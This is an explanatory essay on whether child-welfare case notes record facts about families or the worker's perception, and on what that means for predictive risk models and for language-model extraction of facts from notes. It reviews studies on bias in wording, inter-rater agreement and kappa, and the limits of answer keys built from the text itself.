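# Do case notes record events or the writer's perception? Error and bias in written records used for prediction

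## How case notes are written and become data for prediction

A case note is a free-text entry in which a worker records a contact, an observation or a decision about a person or family. Social workers write them after home visits and phone calls, and police officers and clinicians write similar records. A single note covers one encounter. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (Lin, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that notes become more valuable as they accumulate, because a series can show whether a housing crisis settled or a referral led to anything.

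*Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than 3 million notes from one US county, reports that child-protection agencies are actively looking for software to extract information from case notes. Some researchers have gone further and tried to use the notes for prediction. Both uses depend on whether a note records the family or the worker's impression of the family.

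Child welfare, the public system that responds to suspected abuse and neglect of children, is a good case for examining this because it makes serious decisions and produces an enormous amount of paperwork. In 2024, US agencies responded to 2,058,720 reports and counted 532,228 children as victims, according to the Child Welfare League of America's summary *National 2026* (2026).

### One case, from report to outcome

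Suppose a teacher phones a county hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry three mornings in a row. The call-taker writes the first text in the file, recording in their own words what the teacher alleges, who lives in the home, and what the agency did about the call. A screener, who is sometimes the call-taker, then decides whether the allegation meets the state's legal definition of maltreatment and how urgent it is. Screeners "screen in" a report by sending it on for a response, or "screen out" a report by closing it or pointing the caller elsewhere. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, note that agencies often make this decision without visiting the family or speaking to them.

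The screener passes this case to an investigator. In Wisconsin, for example, the Department of Children and Families gives workers either 24 hours or five business days to make contact, and then 60 days to gather information. The investigator visits the home, talks to the mother, the boy and the teacher, and writes a note on each contact. *Case Note and Meetings Documentation* (2021), from the Florida Department of Children and Families, requires workers to enter such notes in the system within two business days. The free text should contain the most pertinent facts and observations, and can be written in fragments. If a child discloses something likely to start a criminal investigation, the worker should record both the questions and the answers as closely as possible.

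The investigator then marks the report "substantiated" if the evidence makes it more likely than not that maltreatment occurred. In Wisconsin this finding is separate from the decision about the child's safety, and it does not determine whether the family gets services. "Substantiated" therefore does not necessarily mean that the child is in danger, nor does "unsubstantiated" necessarily mean that nothing is wrong.

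Suppose the investigator substantiates neglect, a judge orders the boy into foster care and the agency opens a case. A case manager, a supervisor and outside service providers now add to the written record. At the agency described in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a service plan sets goals for the family and running notes track progress towards them. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes a Midwestern agency where a Family Preservation Services team works with birth parents towards reunification, meaning the child's return to them. The agency's guide lists what to record for every family visit: the quality of the interaction, the reason for any supervision, any concerns, and how receptive the parent was to communicating with the child's caregiver.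 Staff there update notes every two weeks and spend about half their time on documentation. Over about seventeen months, the team wrote 9,719 entries on 310 families.

The content of a case note depends a good deal on who writes it. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) analysed family-preservation workers' notes, which came from continuing face-to-face contact, rather than investigators' notes, which held "perceived" risks from first meetings. An investigator may see a family's kitchen once, while a family-preservation worker may see it twenty times.

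Federal law requires a court hearing on the boy's permanent home within twelve months of his entry into care. If the team recommends reunification, it submits its notes to the district attorney's office, and a judge decides. The court usually wants to see that the parent has completed the case plan. Reunification accounts for 48 per cent of exits from foster care and adoption for 27 per cent, according to Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026). When the case closes, the caseworker writes a summary. In *Child Protective Services*, the federal government's guide for caseworkers, DePanfilis (2018) advises caseworkers to record any risks that may remain when a family drops out early, so that the information is available if somebody reports the family again.

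### What the notes are for

The most obvious use of case notes is to record what has happened. Cases last months and workers leave, so whoever takes over the boy's file needs that history. Notes can also become evidence, and Florida warns its staff that lawyers may subpoena them and use them in court. Agencies use notes to show that they made the "reasonable efforts" to help the family that the law requires, and supervisors check the notes for this. DePanfilis also tells caseworkers that good records may reduce or remove their personal liability if someone sues.

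A worker may write different things depending on which of these uses they have in mind. A worker writing for the next caseworker has reason to record a hunch about the mother's new boyfriend. The same worker might leave the hunch out if they are thinking about cross-examination, and record the three voicemails instead.

Caseworkers would have to select what to record even without such pressures, and some manuals acknowledge this. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Child Welfare Manual* (2019) states that "no record can accurately reproduce everything that is said and done" and tells workers to record what they think is most significant. It also tells them, in most instances, to destroy their handwritten notes after typing them up, which leaves later readers nothing to check the selection against. Parents may add their own statement to the file, and the agency may add a reply.

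Some omissions follow from rules. Florida forbids workers to mention a family member's HIV infection specifically and has them write "chronic illness" or something similar. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found notes from the Midwestern agency in which workers said they had left out details because a criminal investigation was under way. Software that assumes a problem is absent from the home because the note doesn't mention it will get such cases wrong.

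The guidance is meant to separate what a worker saw from what the worker concluded. DePanfilis asks for "behavioral descriptors", meaning specific observed behaviour instead of labels. In her example, a note that Mr. Smith "appeared to be intoxicated" should add that his eyes were red, that he had trouble standing and that his breath smelled of alcohol at 10 a.m. A later reader can then judge whether the observations support the conclusion. But the reader still relies on the worker for those observations, and sees only the ones the worker thought worth writing down.

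### Forms and fixed fields

Case notes contain free text and structured data, which is entered in fixed fields such as dates, codes, scores and tick-boxes. A Florida note includes an automatic time stamp, the start and end of the contact, a list of participants and, for a failed visit, a "Reason Not Seen". Most existing prediction tools use these fields rather than the free text because they are easy to count.

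A risk assessment is a standard form on which a worker or parent rates a family on fixed items. The agency in Moon and colleagues' study used two. On the Adult-Adolescent Parenting Inventory (AAPI), parents rate their own attitudes to parenting from 1 to 10, and low scores mean high risk. On the NCFAS, the caseworker scores areas such as the home, the parents' abilities and the child's well-being from −3 to +2, where 0 means adequate. Both are supposed to be completed at intake and again at discharge, but some scores were missing because parents refused or were in hospital or jail, or because the worker judged the case too minor to need an assessment.

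Forms and notes both contain judgment, but the judgment is harder to see in a form. An NCFAS score of −2 records a caseworker's opinion without the reasons for it, so DePanfilis wants a narrative beside each completed form to justify the choices. Saxena and colleagues stress that text leaves room for doubt, and it can also include details such as a father's remorse or the loss of a job. Text that is later converted into fields still reflects the writer's judgment. Lin and colleagues, who used software to convert notes into structured facts, caution that a field such as the severity of a problem holds a documented judgment, not a truth independent of the observer.

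### Features, labels and proxies

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a future outcome is for a person or family. Its inputs are called features, and the label is the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict. Developers fit a function that links features to the label in old cases, where both are known. For a new family with features x, the function estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that the outcome Y will occur given those features.

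The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores hotline calls in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Chouldechova and colleagues could choose features from more than 800 variables, covering earlier referrals, welfare, jail, probation and behavioural health for everyone associated with a call. The label was whether a child who was screened in would enter foster care within two years.

The county wanted to know which children would come to serious harm, but harm at home often goes unseen, and no database records it. So the developers used foster care placement as a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for one nobody can observe directly. They chose placement because the records show it clearly and they considered it a good stand-in for severe maltreatment. Also, call screeners do not make placement decisions, which lowers the risk that staff will bring about the outcome the model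 predicts.

The developers also tried to predict whether someone would report a screened-out family again. This second label worked less well because people report families for many reasons, many of which do not call for protective services. Then a Pennsylvania statute expanded the group of people who must report suspected abuse, which raised the number of referrals counted for the label.

Software can turn notes into numbers that a predictive model uses as features. Moon and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that occur together and describes each text as a mixture of these groups. It reduced each family's collected notes to 19 proportions, and the label was whether the child went home. Other systems use information extraction, which pulls names, relations or facts out of text. Notes can also affect the label even when they are not given to the model, because the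 judge who decides on placement or reunification has read, or heard about, what the worker wrote.

### Kinds of error

Ground truth is what was actually true, against which someone could check a record or a prediction. For the investigator's visit to the boy's home, it includes how much food was in the kitchen that afternoon, even if nobody looked.

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded value, R, and the true value, T: E = R − T. For example, an investigator might check the refrigerator but not the cupboard, and write "no food in home" when the cupboard holds four days' groceries.

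Random error is measurement error that is unrelated to who is described and averages out over many records. For example, when workers guess the number of dirty dishes in a home, some guess too high and others too low, and they do so equally in every kind of household.

Differential error is error whose size or direction depends on the group of the person described. For example, a worker might describe the same sink full of dishes as "lived-in" at a white family's home and "unsanitary" at a Black family's. Collecting more records does not fix this, because the average error within each group stays the same.

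(There is a duller possibility. If every worker in an agency overstates mess by the same amount for everyone, the error neither averages out nor favours a group. All the scores are too high, but their order is right.)

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. If an investigator counts a mother's beds, toys and kitchen appliances correctly, the agency may still misread the total as the quality of her care when it mostly reflects her income. More careful counting would not correct this error, because the mistake is in how the agency interprets the count.

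### The question, and three answers to it

Suppose an investigator writes, "Mother seemed uninterested in her son during visit." The sentence may accurately report how the mother seemed to the investigator, but she may have been barely awake after finishing a night shift two hours earlier. A note can therefore be accurate about what the writer perceived and still be wrong about the family. A worker may also see the family clearly but write defensively. The question is how much a reader or a model can infer about the family from the note, for which kinds of statement, and whether the answer differs by the family's race or class.

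One view is that case notes record the writer's perception. Moon and colleagues, for example, write that notes are "not uniform nor the ground truth". On this view, notes are good evidence about caseworkers and agencies but poor material for predicting what will happen to a family.

Some research treats case notes as evidence of fact. Notes contain information that tick-boxes don't capture, and a careful reader or a good program can extract it. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*. They test whether a small language model can sort child-welfare records by type of substance, using the categories of the standard American psychiatric manual.

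The third view treats a note as an imperfect measurement that can be checked against a better one before anyone decides whether to trust or discard it. If the error is small, random, or at least known, the note is usable for some purposes.

If notes are mostly perception, two workers who visit the same kitchen should often disagree, and their notes should match outside records poorly. If notes are mostly fact, they should match well, at least on concrete matters such as a drug or a date. Someone who holds the instrument view expects the match to vary by type of statement and wants to measure it, which requires a second, independent record of the same event. A laboratory test may provide that record for the drug, but the mother's lack of interest is recorded only in the note.

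## The case that notes record the writer's perception

People who hold this view argue that even an honest, careful caseworker can only write down how a visit looked to them, and that a lot can be lost or added between the visit and the text. Moon and colleagues make this argument most fully for child welfare. Three of the four researchers had already presented much of it in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, so a good part of the case comes from one research group's reading of notes by family-preservation workers.

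### From the visit to the text

Suppose the investigator visits the hungry boy's home at four o'clock on a Friday and stays for fifty of the week's 10,080 minutes. If the boy's mother cooks at six, the investigator won't see it.

A worker may also be unable to speak with everyone involved during a visit. The US Department of Health and Human Services has published investigation notes online that include the emergency removal of three girls. The worker spoke briefly with a neighbour who was worried about the girls' safety, then took custody of them. The worker couldn't speak with the mother because police were walking her to their car. The entry therefore contains the neighbour's concerns but no response from the mother, even though the worker recorded the visit properly.

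The investigator also notices only some of what is in front of her. Because the call was about food, she looks in the refrigerator and may miss that the boy goes quiet when his mother's boyfriend walks in.

A caseworker has to decide what her observations mean. Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who argues for abolishing the child welfare system, describes one case in Ms. Magazine's podcast episode *Torn Apart* (2023). In 2017 a caseworker knocked at the Colorado home of Vanessa Peoples, got no answer, and saw her two-year-old son undressed at an open window. "My guess is he's fairly neglected," the caseworker told a police officer. Peoples had just given her sons a bath and was cleaning in the basement, where she didn't hear the knock. The caseworker had correctly observed that the boy was undressed, but she guessed at the reason.

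A lawyer who has represented hundreds of accused parents covers the same visit in Reason's *During a Routine Child Services Check, Cops Hog-tied a Mom*. When officers asked Peoples why she hadn't answered the door, she said she was hard of hearing in one ear, and they noted this explanation as a "concern". Neither account shows what the caseworker later wrote about the boy at the window, and Peoples and her lawyer never received the social services file.

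The law gives workers a lot of discretion at this step. Roberts cites a 2020 survey of all fifty states which found that most neglect statutes are very open-ended. In the same episode, a Philadelphia lawyer explains that Pennsylvania defines neglect as a lack of "proper parental care or control". An investigator who finds an empty refrigerator has to decide whether it shows neglect or only that the mother doesn't get paid until Monday.

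The note also depends on the investigator's memory. Under a rule like Florida's, the investigator could visit on Friday and enter the note on Tuesday, after visiting several other homes. James Bell Associates' brief *Language Bias in Child Welfare* (2022) cites evidence that after hearing someone labelled, listeners more readily recall information that fits the stereotype. If the hotline report called the mother a "drug abuser", the investigator may remember the pill bottle on the counter and forget the homework on the table.

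The writer then chooses what to include. *Selective Clients' Trajectories in Case Files* (2015) studied this choice in child protection through interviews with social workers and their managers and observation of social workers on the job. It divides recording into four overlapping phases: meeting the people involved, making notes, entering the record in the computer system and reading it later. Workers filtered out information in every phase, sometimes omitting a topic and sometimes just giving less detail. They often did so deliberately because of social context and norms, or accidentally because of the everyday realities of the job. The computer system played only a minor part. Later readers had to interpret the gaps, so their perception also affected what they took from the file.

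### The choice of words

The investigator still has to put what is left into sentences. The linguistic category model, which James Bell Associates apply to child welfare, sorts wording on a scale from concrete to abstract. Suppose the boy's mother shouted during the visit. A worker could describe it in at least four ways:

| Kind of wording | Example | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | "She raised her voice." | An event that a recording or a second witness could confirm |
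| Interpretive action verb | "She berated the worker." | An event, with the writer's judgment of it built in |
| State verb | "She resents the worker." | A lasting feeling, which nobody can see |
| Adjective | "She is hostile." | A trait, with no event attached |

A reader who doubts the note "she raised her voice" can at least ask who else was in the room, but "she is hostile" describes no specific event to check and sounds like a lasting trait.

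According to the research behind the model, people tend to use abstract words for behaviour they expected and concrete words for behaviour that seems out of character. So a worker who expected trouble may write "hostile", while a worker who likes the mother may write "raised her voice" about the same ninety seconds. If workers expect more trouble from some groups than from others, their wording will produce differential error even when they all heard the same thing. According to the brief, the tendency is stronger when people of similar status discuss somebody of a different status, as when lawyers and caseworkers talk about a parent in court.

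Labels can also spread from one document to the next. If one worker copies "offender" from the intake report into an assessment, and others copy it from there, by the fourth document it may look like a finding that several professionals reached separately. This is plausible, but the brief gives no figures for how often it happens in child welfare files. It relies mainly on evidence from linguistics and medicine, and says that few studies have examined bias in child welfare practice.

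A single word in a case note can reflect the writer's perception. *Rethinking "Risk"* quotes a note about a father who has refused all services and says he will file for custody. In the note, he "was very upset", while the family-preservation worker "kindly wanted to do an assessment for safety". A second witness might confirm that the worker offered an assessment and that the father refused it. But "kindly" is the agency's opinion of its own manner, and the father might well have chosen a different word.

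### Does neutral writing solve the problem?

One objection is that agencies train workers not to write like this. DePanfilis, for instance, advises describing bloodshot eyes and unsteady legs, which makes notes more concrete. The training seems to have some effect. Moon and colleagues reviewed notes by hand and found that all of them had a mainly neutral tone and described facts and observations.

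Better questions can also improve what goes into the record. James Bell Associates describe a reform in California in which agencies and families listed "hot words", such as "unfit parent". When a caller used one, the intake worker asked for a description of the behaviour. In the brief's invented example, a caller reports that a boy "always comes to school filthy". After two questions, the caller says that he wears the same clothes several days in a row and that his jacket is oversized, torn and dirty. This is more useful than the first report because it replaces "always" with several days and describes what the caller saw. The brief credits the practice, together with other reforms, with making substantiation less likely for Black and Native American children. Because the agencies made several changes at once, nobody can tell how much the change in wording contributed.

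Even with neutral wording, the writer still chooses what to record. The improved report still contains the word "dirty" and doesn't mention whether anyone asked if the family's washing machine worked.

Moon and colleagues' best example is of agency workers who drove children to visits with their birth parents. Some recorded the emotions the child showed on the way, while others concentrated on the logistics. One might write, "Child cried from the foster home to the agency," and another, "Collected child at 3.10, arrived 3.45." Both sentences are neutral, but only the first would help a judge who wanted to know whether the visits distressed the child.

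The second note is also ambiguous, because the child may have been calm, the driver may not have noticed the crying, or the driver may have noticed and thought it not worth recording. *Rethinking "Risk"* reports the same variation at supervised visits and medical appointments, where some workers described the child's demeanour and others recorded details such as the medication schedule, although the agency had strict documentation standards.

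This is much of what Moon and colleagues mean when they call notes neither uniform nor ground truth. Rules can add to the unevenness, as when workers leave out details because of a criminal investigation. A program that predicts from an individual family's notes therefore depends partly on the habits of whoever was assigned to that family. The researchers also tried to predict outcomes from the notes, and the poor results added to their doubts. They see more value in reading notes in bulk, because thousands of entries together can reveal how an agency works even if each is slanted.

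They also cite a child welfare case from Roberts's book *Torn Apart*, in which two police officers reported on the same home. One recorded that the house was in fair condition and had food in it, while the other recorded that it was dirty and had no food. Unlike the two drivers, the officers seem to have paid attention to the same things but described them in opposite ways.

### Who gets to write the record

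The argument so far would apply to any writer, but Moon and colleagues add that power affects whose perception ends up in the file. The investigator can recommend that the boy stay in foster care, and the mother has no comparable power over the investigator. They may therefore experience the same visit very differently, but only the investigator writes the note. In Missouri the mother can add her own statement, but only alongside a record someone else wrote.

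Unequal power can also change what a true sentence means. "Mother agreed to attend parenting classes" may be accurate, but if she agreed because she thought she would lose her son by refusing, it leaves out the most important thing about the agreement. *Rethinking "Risk"* found that parents had little say over assessments and services, and it warns that a parent who refuses them may face closer surveillance. An agency may also score the refusal as poor cooperation, and at least one risk assessment counts poor cooperation as a sign of danger.

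The researchers found several traces of this pressure in the notes. One worker told a family they were not allowed to speak Spanish during a supervised visit, then explained that they would need an interpreter because the worker wasn't fluent. Another told two parents she had to have documentation from a service, although they had said she could phone the service to check. The parents said they knew they were missing visits with their son, but they had to concentrate on finding stable housing, which they expected the judge to want. A mother who was asked about another psychological evaluation for her child was afraid it would only lead to more medication.

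These examples pose a problem for the argument, because the researchers warn that notes may omit or underplay coercion, yet their evidence of coercion comes from notes. The worker may have recorded the instruction about Spanish because they saw nothing wrong with it and so had no reason to hide it. Notes may therefore be quite a good source on pressure that the writer regards as normal, but they will be worse on conduct that the writer knows to be bad, or on fear that the parent never expressed.

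The researchers suspect that workers leave their own mistakes out of case notes. Their example is a case manager who refused to let two parents visit their child together. They read this as the worker putting her own comfort first and using an unfinished assessment as an excuse, and they point out that it came to light only because a colleague wrote it down. But the colleague also recorded other reasons for the refusal, including the father's mental health condition and a history of domestic violence. Many readers would call the refusal sensible. The researchers' account of the note is also a perspective, and they only "hypothesize" that many similar episodes went unrecorded.

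Asking parents directly is a better way to find out what notes leave out. In Finland, Vierula (2014), in *Lastensuojelun asiakkuus ja asiakirjat vanhempien kokemuksina*, interviewed seven mothers whose children the authorities had taken into care. She compared the mothers' stories of being clients with what they told her about the documents, and found three relationships: the two accounts could agree, the mother's story could correct the record, or it could dispute the record. Seven interviews are too few to show how common each relationship is, but they are evidence against the idea that parents simply reject whatever officials write.

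Roberts takes the argument from power much further. She regards child welfare as a "family-policing system" designed to control poor, Black and Indigenous families. Child Welfare Monitor's *Torn apart* (2022), a hostile review of her book, calls it "sadly misguided" for readers who care about accuracy in history or data, though it grants that she has some valid points. The argument from power doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because even at a well-meaning agency the worker writes the file and the mother has a lot to lose by arguing.

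### What a mention of risk means

*Rethinking "Risk"* also examined what it means when the word "risk", or something like it, appears in a note. The researchers analysed 12,391 entries on 462 families using a topic model that they could steer with "anchor words". These included "neglect", "violent" and "drug" for risks within the family, "rent" and "job" for problems such as housing and work, and "court" and "voicemail" for procedure. The model produced 19 topics, which four of the researchers labelled after reading the keywords and sample notes.

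They then took the families with 40 or more agency contacts, put each family's notes in date order, split them into ten parts of equal word count, and tracked the topics from part to part. Talk of risk rose and fell over a case, roughly in step with talk of housing, money and procedure, rather than simply building up. The researchers conclude that no estimate of risk at a single moment gives a true picture of a family. A worker may mention a problem, such as a child being bullied at school, simply because it was worth noting that day, and it may be gone a month later.

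The agency's response can also turn a problem into a mark on the family's record. One parent told her worker that she thought the home had rodents and that the landlord was slow to call an exterminator. The worker helped by phoning the landlord, but a home safety assessment followed and permanently recorded the hazard in the parent's case file. If this happens often, some families who ask for help will look riskier on paper than families who keep quiet about the same problems.

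That is a good reason not to read every mention of risk as a lasting danger. The rise and fall of the topics is weaker evidence. A topic model measures how much of the text concerns a subject. If a worker spends a fortnight chasing a therapist and writes up every voicemail, the share of text about risk will fall even if nothing at home has changed. Equal amounts of text can also cover different lengths of time, since a quiet month may take up three lines and one bad weekend three pages. The result shows that workers' attention to risk varies over a case, but someone who thinks notes record perception should hesitate to infer that the danger varied in the same way.

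### A perspective can still be accurate

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that notes are false. The driver who recorded the crying and the driver who recorded the times both had a perspective, and both may have been right. The 2015 study of filtering found that social workers left things out, but a file can still be accurate about what it includes.

Roberts's two officers are a harder case, and they disagree in two ways. "Fair condition" and "dirty" may describe the same floor by different standards. The officer who called it dirty may have grown up in a spotless house, and the other may have just come from a much worse one. That disagreement might shrink if the police department defined its terms. The officers also disagree about whether the home had food. Unless they came at different times, or one opened a cupboard that the other didn't, one of them was wrong about a plain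 fact.

The argument also proves less than some of its wording suggests, because the people who make it rely on notes as evidence of fact. In their 2022 paper, Saxena and colleagues call caseworkers' narratives a "more credible source of information" than other administrative data about how workers deal with families. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* still describes notes as a rich source of insight into a family's experience of the system. A researcher can consistently trust notes about the agency and distrust them as predictors of a child's future. But if one note can establish that a worker told a family not to speak Spanish, another can establish that a worker called a shop about a mother's stove. The objection is much stronger against words like "uninterested", "hostile" or "receptive", where the writer's judgment is most of the content and there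 may be no other record.

Neither Moon and colleagues nor *Rethinking "Risk"* counts how often notes are wrong, and we can't work out the rate from one contradiction between two officers. Suppose two officers visit each home separately, and each has a probability *e* of getting the food question wrong. They contradict each other when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If each officer is right 95 per cent of the time, *e* is 0.05 and the probability of a contradiction is 0.095, so about 95 of every 1,000 homes would have contradictory reports. Anyone looking for a shocking example would find one, even though most reports were correct.

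The calculation assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent, but people who hold the perception view have good reason to doubt that. If two officers have both read that the mother is a "drug abuser", they may overlook the same bag of groceries and write reports that agree but are both wrong.

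## The case that notes hold usable facts about families

People who want to use case notes as evidence can accept that every worker has a point of view and still argue that much of what workers write doesn't depend on it. Suppose the investigator writes this after visiting the hungry boy's home: "Heating off since 3 March. Saw mother's two texts to landlord. Grandmother sleeping on sofa since February. Mother missed clinic appointment Tuesday. Teacher says boy has eaten at breakfast club all week."

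Case notes can record facts that don't depend on the investigator's opinion of the family. An investigator who liked a mother more would still find her radiators cold. If she disputes an entry, someone can check the dates on text messages, look at the clinic's attendance records, or call her child's teacher.

The fixed fields for the same visit might hold an allegation code, two times and a risk score, but they probably have no place for the grandmother, who could be the reason the boy isn't alone when his mother works nights. Notes can also show change. If the investigator records that the landlord repaired the heating on 20 March, a later reader knows that the boy spent seventeen days in a cold home, which scores from intake and discharge can't show.

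Fixed fields can miss a lot about a family. Perron, Victor and colleagues (2019) report in *Detecting substance-related problems in narrative investigation summaries of child abuse and neglect* that Michigan's risk assessment had a single item on substance abuse, which covered only caregivers. Under state policy, however, investigators were supposed to describe problems such as substance abuse in their written summaries. The summaries were therefore a better place to look for drug problems involving other relatives, such as an uncle selling heroin from the home. In *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, Lukmanjaya, Butler and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that research often relies on structured data and may overlook details that would help in designing services.

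Workers also often have evidence beyond their own impressions. *Parental substance use*, a study of court reports from two California counties, found that workers cited several sources and types of evidence about parents' drug and alcohol use. A claim is harder to dismiss as one worker's perception if a laboratory, a relative and a police officer all support it. However, the workers wrote these reports to persuade a court that a child needed protection, so they had little reason to look for evidence against that conclusion.

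The practical argument for information extraction is that a busy person may not find the facts even when they are in the file. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025), social workers in a Southeast Asian country said they had to document "anything and everything" and then struggled to piece a case together from many pages of notes.

### How software finds a drug problem

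Perron and colleagues started with 75,809 summaries of substantiated Michigan investigations from 2015 to 2017, averaging 472 words each. They randomly sampled 4 per cent from each county, for a total of 3,094. Trained reviewers read these and decided whether the caseworker had documented the use, manufacture or sale of drugs or alcohol as a cause of maltreatment or a risk factor for it. The researchers left out cannabis because many summaries mentioned it without enough detail to tell whether it put a child at risk. They discarded 138 summaries as ambiguous, then trained software on three-quarters of the rest and tested it on the remaining 739.

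The simplest program counted phrases such as "getting high", subtracted phrases such as "no drug use", and flagged any summary with a score above zero. Its results matched the reviewers' 78.3 per cent of the time, and it overestimated the share of families with a substance problem by about half. A better program, a random forest, combined many decision trees and used the reviewers' answers to identify which words were associated with a substance problem.

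Victor, Perron and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of Text Mining and Machine Learning Models*, report that the best random forest agreed with the reviewers on 93.2 per cent of summaries. It flagged 84.9 per cent of the summaries in which reviewers had found a problem (its sensitivity) and correctly left 96.7 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

Raw agreement can be misleading. If 70 per cent of summaries describe no substance problem, a useless program that always answers "no" will agree with the reviewers 70 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

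κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. By convention, researchers call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". The three percentages for the random forest imply that reviewers found a problem in about 30 per cent of the summaries. For 1,000 summaries, that gives roughly these numbers:

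| | Software finds a problem | Software finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds a problem | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Reviewer finds none | 23 | 677 | 700 |
| Total | 278 | 722 | 1,000 |

The software and the reviewer agree on 255 + 677 = 932 summaries, so observed agreement is 0.932. If the software had assigned its 278 flags at random, the two would have agreed on a "yes" with probability 0.300 × 0.278 and on a "no" with probability 0.700 × 0.722, which add up to 0.589. Kappa is therefore (0.932 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.589), or about 0.83. The program that always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0.

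The published kappas, from 0.81 to 0.88, come from a slightly different test. Four reviewers independently read the same 91 summaries, and their kappa with one another was 0.84. The researchers then replaced each reviewer in turn with the software and recalculated kappa. Agreement stayed about as high, so the software could replace a human reader on this task.

That is a good result, although the software and people would presumably have disagreed most on the summaries that the researchers discarded as ambiguous. The table also shows why a program can be better at counting families than at identifying them. It flags 278 families where the reviewers flag 300, which is close enough for many statewide estimates, but it misses 45 of those 300, or about one in seven.

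### What newer software can extract

Since then, researchers have turned to language models, which can follow a written definition without first being trained on thousands of coded examples. Many choose small models that run on an agency's own computers, so that confidential records stay within the agency.

In *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025) tested small language models on 500 Michigan summaries for each of four topics. One model that reasoned before answering reached a kappa of 0.96 for opioids, 0.93 for substance problems generally, 0.89 for firearms and 0.74 for domestic violence. The lower score for domestic violence isn't surprising, because it is harder to identify from individual words than a drug like heroin, whose name is nearly always unambiguous. A mention of "mother's boyfriend", for example, may refer to a man who protects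 her or one who hits her.

The scores for opioids and firearms are a little less impressive than they look, because earlier researchers had produced those answer keys by searching for listed words. In *Prevalence and context of firearms-related problems in child protective service investigations*, a dictionary search flagged 2,397 of the 75,809 Michigan summaries. About 96 per cent of these did involve a firearm, but only 79 per cent of the summaries involving a firearm described a firearm-related problem. The rest mentioned a gun but gave no sign that it threatened the child.

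Rare facts are also harder to find reliably than these tests suggest. Half of the summaries in each of Qi and colleagues' tests contained the fact the model had to detect, but only about 3 per cent of ordinary summaries involve a firearm. If a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of summaries that don't involve a firearm, it will make two or three mistakes among the 250 such summaries in the test. In 1,000 ordinary summaries, it will make about ten mistakes and there will be only about thirty real cases, so roughly a quarter of its flags will be wrong.

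Perron and colleagues' 2026 study used a model to identify the substances in case records. For each of seven categories, a reviewer checked about 100 records that the model had flagged. The model was correct for all of the alcohol and opioid records, 99 per cent of the cannabis and stimulant records, and 92 per cent of the sedative records, with kappas from 0.94 to 1.00. It was correct for only 56 per cent of the hallucinogen records and 35 per cent of the inhalant records. These drugs are rare, and the words for them also have everyday meanings. The model classed tubes for snorting cocaine and heroin as evidence of inhalants, and mistook a solvent used with crack cocaine for LSD because the worker had called it "acid".

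The researchers checked whether the model's flags were right, but not how often it missed a particular substance. They also ran it twice on the same records. For stimulants, the two runs gave the same answer 92.1 per cent of the time, but most of those matching answers were "absent". Of the 2,131 records that the model flagged for stimulants at least once, it flagged 484, or 23 per cent, in only one run.

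Whether a parent cooperates with social workers is harder to establish. Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, tried to do so from 29,770 reports on 12,607 child-protection cases in the Swiss canton of Zurich. Their definition of non-cooperation mixed checkable facts, such as missed appointments, with judgments, such as whether anyone could motivate the parent to adopt new perspectives. For a sample of 100 reports, two experts classified each parent separately and settled their disagreements. The best language model matched their final answers 89 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

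The software did better for mothers (0.85) than for fathers (0.66). Before they conferred, the two experts had also agreed more often about mothers. Stoll and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reports, because social workers tend to contact fathers later and write less about them. If so, the software's accuracy for fathers depends partly on how much effort social workers made to meet them.

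Police narratives give similar results. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, had two non-experts read 500 accounts of encounters written by Boston police officers, looking for signs of mental illness, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. Several language models then classified each account ten times. When GPT-4o, the largest model, answered "negative" all ten times, people agreed in at least 98.9 per cent of cases for every category. Its positive answers were less reliable. For substance misuse, the two readers disagreed with each other on 118 of the 500 accounts, so there was often no obvious right answer.

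### Reading a sentence correctly doesn't make it true

Better models will make fewer of these reading mistakes, but they can't correct a sentence that was wrong when it was written. Suppose a worker mixes up two files and writes "Mother tested positive for methamphetamine" about the boy's mother, who has never taken it. The software and four careful reviewers all mark "stimulant: present", so kappa is 1 even though the note is wrong.

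All of these extraction studies compare software with people who read the same text but hadn't visited the homes, phoned the clinics or seen the laboratory reports. So a kappa of 0.96 for opioids shows that the software and the reviewers interpreted what caseworkers wrote about opioids in nearly the same way, but it is no evidence of how often the caseworkers were right. Qi and colleagues call their answer keys "ground-truth" classifications, which can be confusing because the keys establish at most what the text means, not what was true of the family.

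The researchers mostly recognise this limit. Stoll and colleagues found non-cooperation by at least one parent in 31 per cent of cases, but they warn against treating their figures as true rates, because the software can assess only what the reports contain. Relins and colleagues note that agreement between a model and a person "doesn't always confirm correctness", because both may interpret an ambiguous passage the same way.

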